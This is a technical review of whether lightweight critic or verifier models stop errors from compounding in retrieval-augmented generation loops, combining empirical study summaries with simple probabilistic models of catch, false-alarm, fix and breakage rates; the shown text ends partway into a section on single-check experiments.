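# Critic Models in Retrieval-and-Generation Loops: Do They Stop Errors from Compounding?

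## How retrieval-and-generation loops compound errors, and what a critic is for

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from retrieved documents as well as from memory. A search component, the retriever, uses the user's question to fetch a few passages from a collection, and the language model, or generator, writes an answer from the question and those passages. Engineers adopted the design mainly to reduce hallucination, the production of fluent but unfounded statements, and to give models access to facts missing from their training data. The simplest systems search once and answer once. Many current systems alternate between searching and writing, using the text the model has just written to choose the next search. Every later step can then build on an early mistake. A common safeguard is a critic (or verifier), a second and often much smaller model that judges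 passages, intermediate steps or answers before the system acts on them. It is an open question whether critics stop errors from compounding, only slow the process, or make it worse.

Systems that alternate between retrieval and generation are called agentic RAG. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey meant to standardize the field's terms, uses that name only for systems in which the language model chooses at every step whether to search with a newly written query, reason, call another tool, or stop and answer. The model bases each choice on a working memory of what it has retrieved and concluded so far. In the survey's notation, a conclusion *c* reached at step *t* is added to the memory *M*, so that *M*(*t*+1) = *M*(*t*) ∪ {*c*}. This update adds false conclusions in the same way as true ones. The process is a closed loop when generated text shapes later retrieval or generation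 in this way, with no outside check on truth.

### From one wrong name to a false answer

Take an invented question: at which university did the designer of the Kestrel Bridge study? Answering it takes two hops, meaning two linked facts. Suppose the collection holds a passage saying that Ruth Amory drew up the plans for the bridge, and another saying that Amory studied in Glasgow. It also holds several pages about Edmund Vale, whose firm built the bridge.

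1. The model searches for "Kestrel Bridge designer". The top result is a local-history page about "Edmund Vale's bridge", and the model notes Vale as the designer.
2. It writes the next query from that note: "Edmund Vale engineer university". Amory's name is not in the query, so the pages about her rank low.
3. The search returns a biography of Vale, who studied at Leeds and whose best-known work was the Kestrel Bridge. This reads like confirmation. But the query contained Vale's name, and a page linking Vale to his most famous job was likely to come back whether or not he designed it.
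4. The model answers that the bridge's designer, Edmund Vale, studied at the University of Leeds.

The answer is fluent and cites a real passage, but it is false. Its second half is even grounded, which means that the retrieved text supports it, not that it is true.

Retrieval drift, as Mishra and colleagues describe it, is a gradual divergence between the evolving query and what the user originally wanted to know. Self-confirming retrieval happens in step 3, where a search built on a hypothesis returns passages that seem to support it. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) points out that relevance ranking returns the best available candidates even when none of them contains the needed fact. This makes both problems worse and can make a gap in the evidence look like a complete chain.

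Real traces look much the same. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for the spouse of the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, but an agent may fix on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use the rest of its budget researching Nell's marriage. In a trace from *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025), a system given a vague question about a Chris Cornell lyric dropped Cornell's name from its second query and answered "Eric Clapton".

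### How often early errors spread

Drift does seem to be common. Wei and colleagues ran an existing agentic system on 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions need two to four linked facts. Between 66% and 69% of its wrong answers lacked at least one required passage, and the share rose from 62% on two-hop questions to 81% on four-hop ones. That rise is limited evidence of drift, since longer questions need more passages and so offer more chances to miss one. Better evidence comes from a test in which they kept the retriever and the collection fixed but gave the agent a running list of the sub-questions still open. Wrong answers with a missing passage fell from 382 to 234 with one search model and from 383 to 274 with another. This suggests that the original system could have retrieved a good part of the missing evidence if it had kept searching.

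Self-confirming retrieval depends heavily on the model. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small fictional document collections and compared a question asked alone with the same question plus a wrong guess that the user asked the agent to check. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the wrong guess cut the share of trials in which the search returned any counter-evidence by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy by 43.5. Three Claude models from Anthropic (Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) showed no detectable effect. Three other models mostly found and opened the counter-evidence but still lost 15 to 22 points of accuracy, so searching for better evidence would not have been enough to prevent their errors.

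This experiment differs from a closed loop, though, because the planted guess came from a user, and the models may simply have deferred to the user. When the agents wrote their own first hypothesis, which is closer to step 1 above, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

Agents also recover from many early errors. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) altered one fact in the passages an agent had retrieved at a chosen hop. The agents still answered correctly after 71% of these faults at hop 1, 70% at hop 2 and 27% at hop 3. The false value appeared in a later query in only 19 of 301 cases, about 6%. The drop at hop 3 is weak evidence that late errors leave no time for repair, because there were only 48 such cases, and in a separate set-up with cruder faults, such as empty or irrelevant search results, recovery was 82% at both hop 1 and hop 3. A more important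 caveat is that the researchers corrupted only the agent's copy of the passage, so a later search could still fetch the true version from the collection.

Audits of commercial systems support the same conclusion. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) analyzed the traces of "deep research" agents, which plan, search and summarize over many rounds to write a report. On 100 queries chosen for their tendency to provoke hallucination, the agents fabricated 10% to 15% of their claims. Yet in the five systems whose plans were visible, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions were based on an earlier hallucinated claim. Errors that did spread tended to start early. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, over 57% of the source errors occurred in the first third of the trace.

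So compounding within a single question seems real but inconsistent, and a critic's benefit has to be measured against a loop that already repairs a fair number of its own mistakes. The strongest argument for adding a critic is that the information needed to correct an error is often already in the record, but agents don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyzed failed runs by agents on long tasks. In 72% of those runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of these cases no agent acted on it.

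### Three loops, and what divergence means in each

The Kestrel Bridge error could do damage well beyond one answer. It depends on where the output goes next.

When a system works on a single question, its output goes into its working memory and becomes the next query or premise. The loop ends when the system answers, so the worst outcome is one wrong answer. The relevant measure is the share of wrong steps at each position in the sequence.

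Output lasts longer with write-back, which adds generated text to the document collection or memory that later answers draw on. Another user's question can then retrieve the sentence about Vale, and the clean copy that allowed recovery in Pothuru and colleagues' experiment may be stored beside a false passage that could be retrieved instead. The measure of compounding here is the share of stored items that are false, or the error rate on a fixed set of questions after each round of write-back. A count of false items would mislead because it rises in any growing store unless every new item is true.

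Errors can compound through training when accepted outputs become examples for the next version of the generator, the retriever or the critic. An error learned this way is part of the model's weights, so no one can remove it by deleting a passage. Researchers can measure this compounding by testing each successive model on the same questions and comparing its error against answers from a trusted source.

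In all three, error divergence means that true error keeps growing over steps, rounds or stored items instead of levelling off or falling. This is slightly looser than the mathematical meaning of "divergence", because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The definition refers to true error because a critic's approval rate can rise while the answers get worse.

A critic halts divergence if error stops rising, and slows it if error keeps rising at a lower rate. Suppose that error in an unchecked loop runs 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% over four rounds. A critic that changes this to 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% has slowed the growth, while one that changes it to 10%, 14%, 15%, 15% has halted it. The two critics look almost identical after two rounds, so an experiment with a single check can show that a critic helps but not whether it slows or halts the growth.

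A critic can also stop errors from compounding without eliminating them. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) separates errors that a step inherits from errors that it introduces. In its model, a check can intercept only inherited errors, so even perfect checking leaves some corruption as long as new errors keep arising.

### Kinds of critic, and what a verdict sets off

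A lightweight critic is a model that uses far less compute than the generator, typically with a few billion parameters or fewer. The main kinds differ in their inputs and outputs.

An entailment classifier takes a passage and a claim and predicts whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Zhan and colleagues built their audit around one, with a larger language model as a second stage. Their claim checker reached 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, a standard fact-checking benchmark, and 87.3% on the scientific claims in SciFact-Open.

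A small fine-tuned language model can make a less standard judgement. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes four such models, of roughly 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, in Leni, a commercial business-analysis product. One splits a question into the claims it presupposes and accepts or rejects each one.

A step scorer gives each reasoning step or search a numerical score, and the system discards those below a threshold. A stopping controller decides whether to continue the search. The list of open sub-questions that Wei and colleagues used works much like a stopping controller, because the agent may answer only once every sub-question is resolved. But the generator itself decides when a sub-question is resolved. With one of the search models, as missing evidence became rarer, reasoning errors, including premature answers, grew from 9% to 26% of the wrong answers.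 Part of the increase occurred because the list makes premature decisions visible. Even so, accuracy rose only from 44.9% to 50.2%, much less than one might expect from the recovered evidence.

A verdict by itself changes nothing. It has to trigger something, and there are four usual choices:

- **Block and fetch other evidence.** The system rejects the passage or answer and searches or reads again. This does not always need a model. Roh and Han (2026), in *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, tested a fixed rule that refuses any answer until the agent has opened at least one retrieved passage, and accuracy rose by 3.2 to 9.4 points across three benchmarks.
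- **Revise.** The generator gets the criticism and tries again. In Leni's spreadsheet checker, the generator makes a targeted fix and the small model then re-checks it, for at most two rounds.
- **Stop.** The system ends the search and answers, declines to answer, or gives a partial answer that names what it could not support.
- **Escalate to a person.** Mishra and colleagues place this after self-correction has failed to converge. They note the price, which is long delays and tired reviewers who approve everything.

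The choice between revising and declining to answer affects the loop as much as the critic's accuracy does. Revising adds newly generated text to the loop, which may contain new errors. Declining leaves the user without an answer but adds nothing false.

### Four rates

Dastidar describes a check-and-correct loop with four numbers. The catch rate *c* is the share of wrong outputs that the critic flags, so 1 − *c* is the false acceptance rate. The false-alarm rate *f* is the share of correct outputs that the critic flags. The fix rate *r* is the probability that revising a wrong output makes it correct, and the breakage rate *b* is the probability that revising a correct output makes it wrong. A hypothetical batch of 100 outputs shows how these numbers combine.

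| | 20 wrong outputs | 80 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic flags | 14 (*c* = 0.70) | 8 (*f* = 0.10) |
| Critic passes | 6 | 72 |
| Flagged, correct after revision | 7 (*r* = 0.50) | 6 |
| Flagged, wrong after revision | 7 | 2 (*b* = 0.25) |
| Wrong at the end | 13 | 2 |

Delivered error, the share of answers reaching the user that are wrong, falls from 20% to 15%. This is a modest improvement for a critic that catches 70% of mistakes, because half of the mistakes it catches are not repaired and its false alarms lead to two good answers being spoiled. If the system instead withheld all 22 flagged answers, it would deliver 78 answers with 6 wrong, an error rate of about 8%, but it would also withhold 8 correct answers.

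The difference *c* − *f*, here 0.60, is the critic's discrimination, *J*. When *J* is zero, the critic flags wrong and correct outputs equally often, so its verdict carries no information about whether an output is correct, even if it flags many of them. Working out how the four rates combine over many steps requires a mathematical model.

A fix rate near one half has some empirical support. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten command-line agents that check their own results. When a check correctly exposed an error, the agents repaired it 49% of the time on average, with a range from 24% to 76%. These were not RAG systems, but the result is a reason not to count a caught error as a corrected one. Leni's spreadsheet loop had a different weakness. Dastidar measured a fix rate of about 0.75 but a catch rate of only about 0.20.

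### Two expectations

The hope is that a separate check will stop errors from compounding. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, argues that small early errors grow through later steps, and that systems should therefore place a verification gate at every step. A gate would test whether a plan is feasible, whether a reasoning step makes progress and whether an action is safe. If a test failed, the system would resample, roll back or abstain. In the bridge example, a gate after step 1 would check whether any passage names Vale as the designer. None does, so the system would never send the query about Vale's university. The paper proposes measures of success, such as the share of runs in which a gate intercepts an error and the system then recovers, but reports no results for them.

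Mishra and colleagues expect the opposite, also without testing it in an experiment. They describe a problem they call feedback reinforcement instability, in which a critic with the same learned biases as the generator "may approve flawed outputs, leading to divergent behavior rather than convergence." For example, a critic that shares the generator's tendency to equate a bridge's builder with its designer would accept Vale at step 1, and again at step 3, when there is also a biography to support that answer.

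The claim can mean two things. The weaker version is that a biased critic fails to stop a divergence that would have happened anyway. This is plausible, since such a critic catches few of the errors that the generator tends to make, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites reports that a verifier with the same information as the worker adds little. The stronger version is that the critic leaves the loop worse off than no critic at all. A critic that passes everything leaves the loop unchanged, so missing the generator's errors is not enough to make the loop worse. The critic must also raise false alarms that break correct answers, or its approval must give an error more influence than it would otherwise have had, for instance by admitting it to a store as verified. Testing the stronger version requires a comparison with the same loop run without a critic.

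It also isn't always obvious which critics count as separate from the generator. When Dastidar replaced Leni's small spreadsheet checker with the large model that had written the spreadsheets, the loop rescued 2 tasks out of 400 instead of 6. The numbers are tiny and come from the product's own maker, but they suggest that an independent checker works better. However, the small checker had been trained partly on explanations written by Claude Opus 4.6, which was also the generator in that test. A critic can be a separate, much smaller model with a different job and still inherit some of the generator's mistakes.

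## What mathematical models predict for an imperfect critic

Two simple models use the four rates to predict whether a critic can halt the growth of error. Their predictions differ because of one assumption, which is whether a mistake the critic misses can be corrected later. In the model that Dastidar uses, a task is a chain of steps, and any mistake that gets past the critic ruins the final answer. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, instead model a system that keeps revising the same answer, so a later round can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one.

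### A chain in which every error is final

Suppose a task takes *n* steps and the generator gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the final answer is correct only when every step is, it is correct with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.95, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time.

Dastidar puts a critic after every step. A step can then end up right in two ways. The generator may get it right and the step may survive the check, which it does unless the critic raises a false alarm and the revision breaks it. This has probability *p*(1 − *fb*). Or the generator may get the step wrong, the critic may catch the error and the revision may repair it, with probability (1 − *p*)*cr*. Adding the two gives the new success rate per step:

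*p*′ = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

The whole chain succeeds with probability (*p*′)ⁿ. For the earlier batch of 100 outputs, *p* was 0.80 and the formula for *p*′ gives 0.85, which matches the fall in error from 20% to 15%.

Checking helps only if *p*′ is larger than *p*, which means that

(1 − *p*)*cr* > *pfb*

The left side is the share of steps that the critic fixes, and the right side is the share that it breaks. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derives the same condition for any single operation that can fix or break an answer, and credits Liu and Meng with finding it independently. The condition is hard to meet when the generator is already good, because there are few errors to fix and many correct steps to break. Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* shows that *cr* must exceed *fb* multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). This multiplier is 3 for a generator that is right 75% of the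 time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. At 95%, if revision breaks half of the correct steps that the critic flags, a false-alarm rate above about 10.5% makes checking harmful even when the critic catches every error and every repair works.

Reitich's reanalysis of a published GPT-4 result shows the same effect. After one round of self-correction on 200 school mathematics problems, the model's number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. It had only nine wrong answers to fix, and it must have changed at least eight correct answers to wrong ones.

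The table applies the chain formula to a generator with *p* = 0.95.

| Critic | *c* | *r* | *f* | *b* | *p*′ | Success, 10 steps | Success, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 0.950 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| Flags rarely, no false alarms | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0 | – | 0.958 | 0.65 | 0.013 |
| Catches most errors, some false alarms | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.956 | 0.64 | 0.011 |
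| Same, with twice the false alarms | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.933 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Catches most errors, no false alarms | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | – | 0.980 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

The critic that rarely flags anything has roughly the rates Dastidar measured in Leni's spreadsheet checker. A critic that catches four times as many errors does slightly worse than this one if it also flags 5% of correct steps, and worse than no critic if it flags 10%.

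With each of these critics, *p*′ is still below 1, so the chance of success, (*p*′)ⁿ, falls towards zero as the chain gets longer. A better critic only slows the fall. Even with *c* and *r* both at 0.99 and no false alarms, a 1,000-step chain has a 37% chance of success. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows for a similar model that success stays above a fixed target only if the error per step shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. For 90% success over 100 steps, the generator in the table would need *cr* of about 0.98 and no harmful false alarms.

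Such rates are possible. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that completed a million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error by taking a vote at every step and passing on the exact position of every disk. But each move in that puzzle is tiny and exactly specified, unlike a search for the designer of a bridge.

Dastidar infers from the formula that a critic's value grows with the length of the chain, but calls this a hypothesis that has not yet been tested on the Leni data. The formula supports it only in relative terms. With the critic that rarely flags, the system is 1.08 times as likely to succeed over ten steps as it is without a critic, and 2.2 times as likely over a hundred. The critic's absolute benefit peaks at about 6 percentage points, near 21 steps, and then shrinks, because on very long chains the system almost always fails with or without it.

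Much of the harm in the table comes from revising correct steps, and a system can avoid this by discarding a flagged step and generating a new one from scratch. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyzes a chain that retries each step until the critic accepts it. False alarms then waste time but break nothing. With one check per attempt, the chance that an accepted step is wrong is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) + *p*(1 − *f*)]

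and the chance that the chain fails is at most *n* times this. With *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.10, the rates that reduced ten-step success to 0.50 under revision, about 1.2% of accepted steps are wrong and ten steps succeed at least 88% of the time. The cost is small, at about 1.16 attempts per step.

The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the last, but attempts in a retrieval loop often won't be. Searching again for "Kestrel Bridge designer" would return the same page about "Edmund Vale's bridge", and the generator would probably misread it the same way. Retrying is likely to help only if the system also changes the query or the source.

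### Revising the same answer again and again

The model from Wu and colleagues has the same four ingredients under other names. Their probability of accepting a wrong answer, ρ₀, is 1 − *c*, and their probability of rejecting a correct one, ρ₁, is *f*. Their α is the fix rate *r* and their β is the breakage rate *b*. Let *Q*(*t*) be the share of answers that are correct after *t* rounds. If the generator revises every answer in every round, then

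*Q*(*t*+1) = *Q*(*t*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *Q*(*t*))*r*

The share stops changing when the answers that revision breaks balance the ones that it fixes, so that *Qb* = (1 − *Q*)*r*. Solving for *Q* gives the level to which repeated revision tends:

*Q*\* = *r* / (*r* + *b*)

Each round multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − *r* − *b*. If *r* + *b* is greater than 1, the share alternates above and below the level before settling. With *r* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, the level is 37.5%. A system that starts with 70% of its answers correct drops to 44%, then 39%, then 38%. One that starts at 10% climbs towards the same level. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) had already derived an equivalent formula for models that correct their own answers.

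In this model, error therefore always levels off, with or without a critic, though possibly at a very high level. A system whose error settles at 62.5% meets the formal test for halting but is still useless, so the level matters too.

Wu and colleagues use the same quantities to decide when to stop revising. Let *q* be the probability, given all the critic's verdicts so far, that the current answer is already correct. One more revision changes the expected correctness by

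(1 − *q*)*r* − *qb*

which they call the marginal gain. The system should revise while this is positive and stop when it is not. The gain is positive exactly when *q* is below *r*/(*r* + *b*), so the level to which blind revision tends is also the stopping threshold. The critic's own error rates don't appear in the threshold. They matter because the system has to estimate *q* from the critic's verdicts. If the critic separates right from wrong answers poorly, the system can't tell which side of the threshold it is on, and in one of the tests that Wu and colleagues ran this made the rule fail badly.

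Suppose 70% of answers are correct, with *r* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5 as before, so the threshold is 0.375. A critic with *c* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.10 rejects 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 of all answers when they are correct and 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 when they are wrong, so a rejected answer has a 25% chance of being correct. This is below the threshold, and revising the answer raises that chance by 10 percentage points.

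Now suppose the critic has *c* = 0.29 with the same false-alarm rate. An answer it rejects still has a 45% chance of being correct, and revising it would lose almost 6 points on average. The system should therefore ignore the rejection, even though this critic flags wrong answers nearly three times as often as correct ones.

### Revising only after a rejection

Most systems revise an answer only when the critic rejects it. The following extension to that case is this reference's own derivation. A wrong answer becomes correct only if the critic catches it and the revision works, with probability *cr*. A correct answer becomes wrong only if the critic raises a false alarm and the revision breaks it, with probability *fb*. If the critic rechecks every answer in every round, including those that it accepted earlier, the equation becomes

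*Q*(*t*+1) = *Q*(*t*)(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *Q*(*t*))*cr*

and the long-run level becomes

*Q*\* = *cr* / (*cr* + *fb*)

The table shows the share of correct answers over time, starting from 0.70, with *r* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise every answer, no critic | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.375 |
| *c* = 0.70, *f* = 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
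| *c* = 0.29, *f* = 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| *c* = 0.10, *f* = 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.375 |

When *c* equals *f*, discrimination is zero and the two rates cancel, leaving the unchecked level of 0.375. Such a critic slows the decline only because it triggers fewer revisions, and revising at random 10% of the time would have the same effect.

More generally, the long-run level depends on the ratio of *f* to *c*, not on how often the critic flags. Halving both rates leads to the same level in about twice as many rounds. Cutting false alarms by three quarters therefore improves the long-run level more than doubling the catch rate does.

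With the *c* = 0.29 critic, 64% of answers are correct, compared with 37.5% when every answer is revised. But 70% of the original answers were correct, so using this critic is worse than leaving them alone. An experiment that uses repeated unchecked revision as its baseline could therefore easily make a harmful critic look good.

Accuracy in the revision loop rises only while *Q* is below the long-run level. Rearranging that condition gives (1 − *Q*)*cr* > *Qfb*, which is the condition for a critic to help in the chain model, with *Q* in place of *p*. A critic that meets this condition slows the decay in the chain by making each step more reliable, whereas in the revision loop it raises accuracy to a stable level.

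Many real loops stop as soon as the critic accepts an answer. In this variant of the model, with the same rates and unlimited rounds, a system that starts at 0.70 ends at about 0.80 with the stronger critic and stays at about 0.70 with the weaker one. Compared with rechecking accepted answers, stopping lowers the final result only slightly with the stronger critic and prevents nearly all the damage from the weaker one, because most correct answers leave the loop before the critic can wrongly reject them.

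### What separates slowing from halting

Retrieval loops fall somewhere between the two models. A wrong note about Edmund Vale stays in the working memory, as in the chain, but a later search may still contradict it. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes the general case. Each step multiplies the existing error by some factor and adds any new error of its own. Old errors fade if the factor is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. Cai and colleagues point out that validation can reduce the new error without bringing the factor below 1. They offer the formula as a way of thinking about the problem, since a chain of reasoning has no literal multiplier to measure.

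A small change to the chain model puts numbers on the idea (again this reference's own derivation). Suppose that a run which has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *v* at each step. The share of runs on track then tends to

*v* / (1 − *p*′ + *v*)

With *p* = 0.95, *v* = 0.05 and no critic, the stable level is 50%, however long the chain. With *v* = 0, it is zero. Adding the critic that flags rarely, which screens only new steps, raises the level from 50% to 54%. Doubling *v* to 0.10 without any screening raises it to 67%. A very good screening critic, with *p*′ = 0.98 and *v* still at 0.05, would raise it to 71%, so screening is still worth having. But screening can't produce a stable level above zero unless something in the system also corrects old mistakes.

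This suggests that a critic that rereads earlier conclusions in light of new evidence may be more useful than one that checks only each new step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found evidence against the error in the record of most failed runs, and Pothuru and colleagues' agents recovered from most early faults without any critic. Nobody seems to have measured *v* directly in a long retrieval loop, though, and assuming a constant chance of recovery probably overstates recovery from late errors, which leave less time for repair.

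### When the critic shares the generator's mistakes

A critic may catch many errors in general and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. Anchan and Sen model this with an overlap, ρ, the probability that the generator's failure and the critic's failure have the same cause, which reduces the catch rate from *c* to *c*(1 − ρ). A critic that would otherwise catch 70% of errors catches 49% when the overlap is 0.3 and 29% when it is about 0.59.

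In their model the critic never damages a correct output, so overlap can reduce its benefit but cannot make it harmful. Once false alarms are included, overlap can make the critic harmful, because it reduces *cr* but not *fb*. In the ten-step chain, a critic with *c* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05 raised success from 0.60 to 0.64. An overlap of 0.21 cancels this gain, and an overlap of 0.5 lowers success to 0.55, which is worse than having no critic. The revision loop tolerates more overlap. When it starts from 0.70, the critic with *c* = 0.70 stays useful until the overlap reaches about 0.44.

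The harm here still comes from false alarms that break correct work, one of the conditions set out earlier for the claim by Mishra and colleagues. The figures may exaggerate this harm, because the calculation holds *f* fixed while the overlap grows. A critic that resembles the generator might accept more of its answers, both correct and wrong, and so raise fewer false alarms. If *c* and *f* shrank in the same proportion, the long-run level in the revision loop would stay the same, but the loop would take longer to reach it. The models can't determine which of these happens; that requires empirical evidence.

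Anchan and Sen suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that overlap is smaller when the critic works from a fresh context than when a model checks itself at the end of its own long trace. If so, verification would help more when one agent hands over to another. They also count the critic's computation against the same budget as the generator's, so a check is worthwhile only if it prevents more failures than the generator could by using that computation to think longer. A lightweight critic has an advantage because it uses less of the budget, provided that its small size doesn't make it too much worse at telling correct outputs from errors.

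### How well the assumptions hold

The formula *p*ⁿ assumes that steps are independent and equally likely to succeed. Anchan and Sen make a similar assumption, but cite contrary evidence from a paper on long execution tasks by Sinha and others (not the same paper as *Beyond Fluency*). In that work, accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, partly because errors already in the context made new ones more likely. Where that happens, an unchecked chain's chance of success falls faster than *p*ⁿ, and catching an error early helps more than the model predicts.

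Errors can also become more common as the context grows. In a pilot by Anchan and Sen, gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, failed 5.5% of short arithmetic tasks with almost no text before them and 29.5% after about 63,000 tokens of padding. Its arithmetic barely changed. Almost all the extra failures came from leaving out a required answer line, which even a simple critic could catch.

Reitich tested whether rates measured at separate steps combine as the mathematical models require. Mistral, an open model, answered problems after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2, and a Qwen model then checked the answers and fixed those it judged wrong. Multiplying the separately measured rates predicted the two-step outcome fairly well on average, but one predicted probability was off by 13 points. On new problems, the predicted final accuracy for one problem type was off by 12 points when the rates were pooled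 over every type, but by less than 2 when they were measured for that type alone. Combining rates seems workable if they are measured on similar questions, but this may not hold over a hundred steps, since the test covered only two.

Models that assume constant rates can mislead, because fix rates fall as revision continues. In the most favourable setting Wu and colleagues tested, the fix rate dropped from 0.415 in the first round to 0.032 in the fifth, probably because revision fixed the easy errors first. With a breakage rate near 0.02, the first-round figures imply that revision helps until about 95% of answers are correct, while the fifth-round figures put the limit near 62%. A system that is 85% accurate by the fifth round would therefore lose accuracy if it kept revising, even though the first-round figures predict a gain.

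How often a generator breaks correct output during revision depends on what it is given. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when given only its own program, and 100 when also given material written by Mistral. A critic that attaches a long commentary or extra passages to its verdict could plausibly raise *b* too.

The catch rate *c* is an average over different kinds of error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* attributes 44 failed runs to incorrect verification. The original errors included 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs and 4 misread observations, and catching each kind would have required a different check. So *c* changes with the mix of errors, even if the critic stays the same.

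Changing rates also explain how a critic can approve more answers while fewer are correct. The share that it accepts is the correct answers that it passes plus the wrong ones that it misses:

*A* = *Q*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *Q*)(1 − *c*) = (1 − *c*) + *JQ*

If the rates are fixed and *J* is positive, *A* falls whenever *Q* falls. Under Wu and colleagues' formula, a low *J* only makes the fall in approval too small to notice, though they name low discrimination as one way for approval and accuracy to diverge. For approval to rise on average while accuracy falls, at least one of the rates has to change. Suppose that accuracy drops from 70% to 60% while the catch rate drops from 0.70 to 0.50, with *f* steady at 0.10. Approval then rises from 72% to 74%, and anyone who monitors the loop by its approval rate would think that it was improving. Repeated revision could well cause such a shift, because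 it removes the errors that the critic can detect and leaves those that it can't.

**Independent votes.** Repeating a check can catch more errors, but the gain is smaller when the same critic does every check, because it is more likely to miss an error it has already missed once. *PRIME* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for algorithmic reasoning, gives a bound that assumes the checks are independent. Under that assumption, if one check misses 5% of errors, five checks all miss the same error with probability 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million.

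*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) models repeated checks when some errors are harder to detect than others. The errors that pass the first check are disproportionately the hard ones, so each further check removes a smaller share of those that remain. In the paper's main example, half the answers start out wrong, the critic accepts 30% of errors on average, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 0.24% of the answers that pass five checks would be wrong. With the correlation included, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high.

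If the critic always accepts certain errors, extra checks can't remove them. When half the answers are wrong at the start and the critic always accepts 10% of those errors, at most 91% of the answers that pass can be correct. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures a similar error floor for corrective loops, in which a fixed, imperfect critic reduces only the errors it can detect. Majority voting has the same weakness, because adding votes doesn't correct a mistake that the critic makes more than half the time.

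More checks can even lower accuracy if the critic also rejects correct answers. In another of Han's examples, the critic accepts on average 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Accuracy among the answers that pass every check peaks at 79% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. It falls because some wrong answers in this example pass every time, while few correct answers do.

Han's results come from theory and simulated data, but real votes are correlated too. Wu and colleagues had a critic judge each of 300 answers 16 times, then estimated its error rates from the votes alone, assuming the votes were independent. They estimated a 0.23 chance of accepting a wrong answer, but the true value was 0.49. This is probably because the votes can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones that the critic accepts almost every time. Using critics from different model families may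 help less than expected, since Han cites a panel of nine judges from seven families whose votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. Han shows that two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation, if the wrong answers come from the same generator that the critic will check.

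## Experiments in which a critic intervenes once per question

In most tests of critics in RAG, the critic judges the retrieved passages or the finished answer, the system responds at most once, and the researchers score the result. These tests have no later rounds in which an error could grow, but researchers can use them to estimate the four rates that the mathematical models take as given.

The approach goes back to two systems, Self-RAG (2023) and Corrective RAG (2024). Self-RAG trained a language model to write special markers that trigger searches and grade the retrieved passages. Corrective RAG used a separate small model, a fine-tuned T5-large, to score each passage for relevance. If any passage scores high enough, the system keeps the passages and trims them. If all score very low, it discards them and searches the web. Otherwise, it combines the two sources. Yalavarthi (2026), in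 *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt Corrective RAG from free components. The rebuilt version correctly answered 54.4% of 1,385 questions about obscure subjects, compared with 51.4% for plain RAG.

### A pass-or-fail gate on retrieval

Corrective RAG's grader is small by current standards, but many later systems use a large general model as the critic, which is slow and expensive when it has to judge every search. In *Tiny-Critic RAG*, Wu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a much smaller model could replace it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, to read a question with its retrieved passages and output a single token meaning pass or fail. The software blocks every other token, so the verdict comes without explanation or qualification and takes little longer than reading the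 input. The generator answers from the passages if they pass; otherwise, the system runs a fallback search and the generator uses the old and new passages together.

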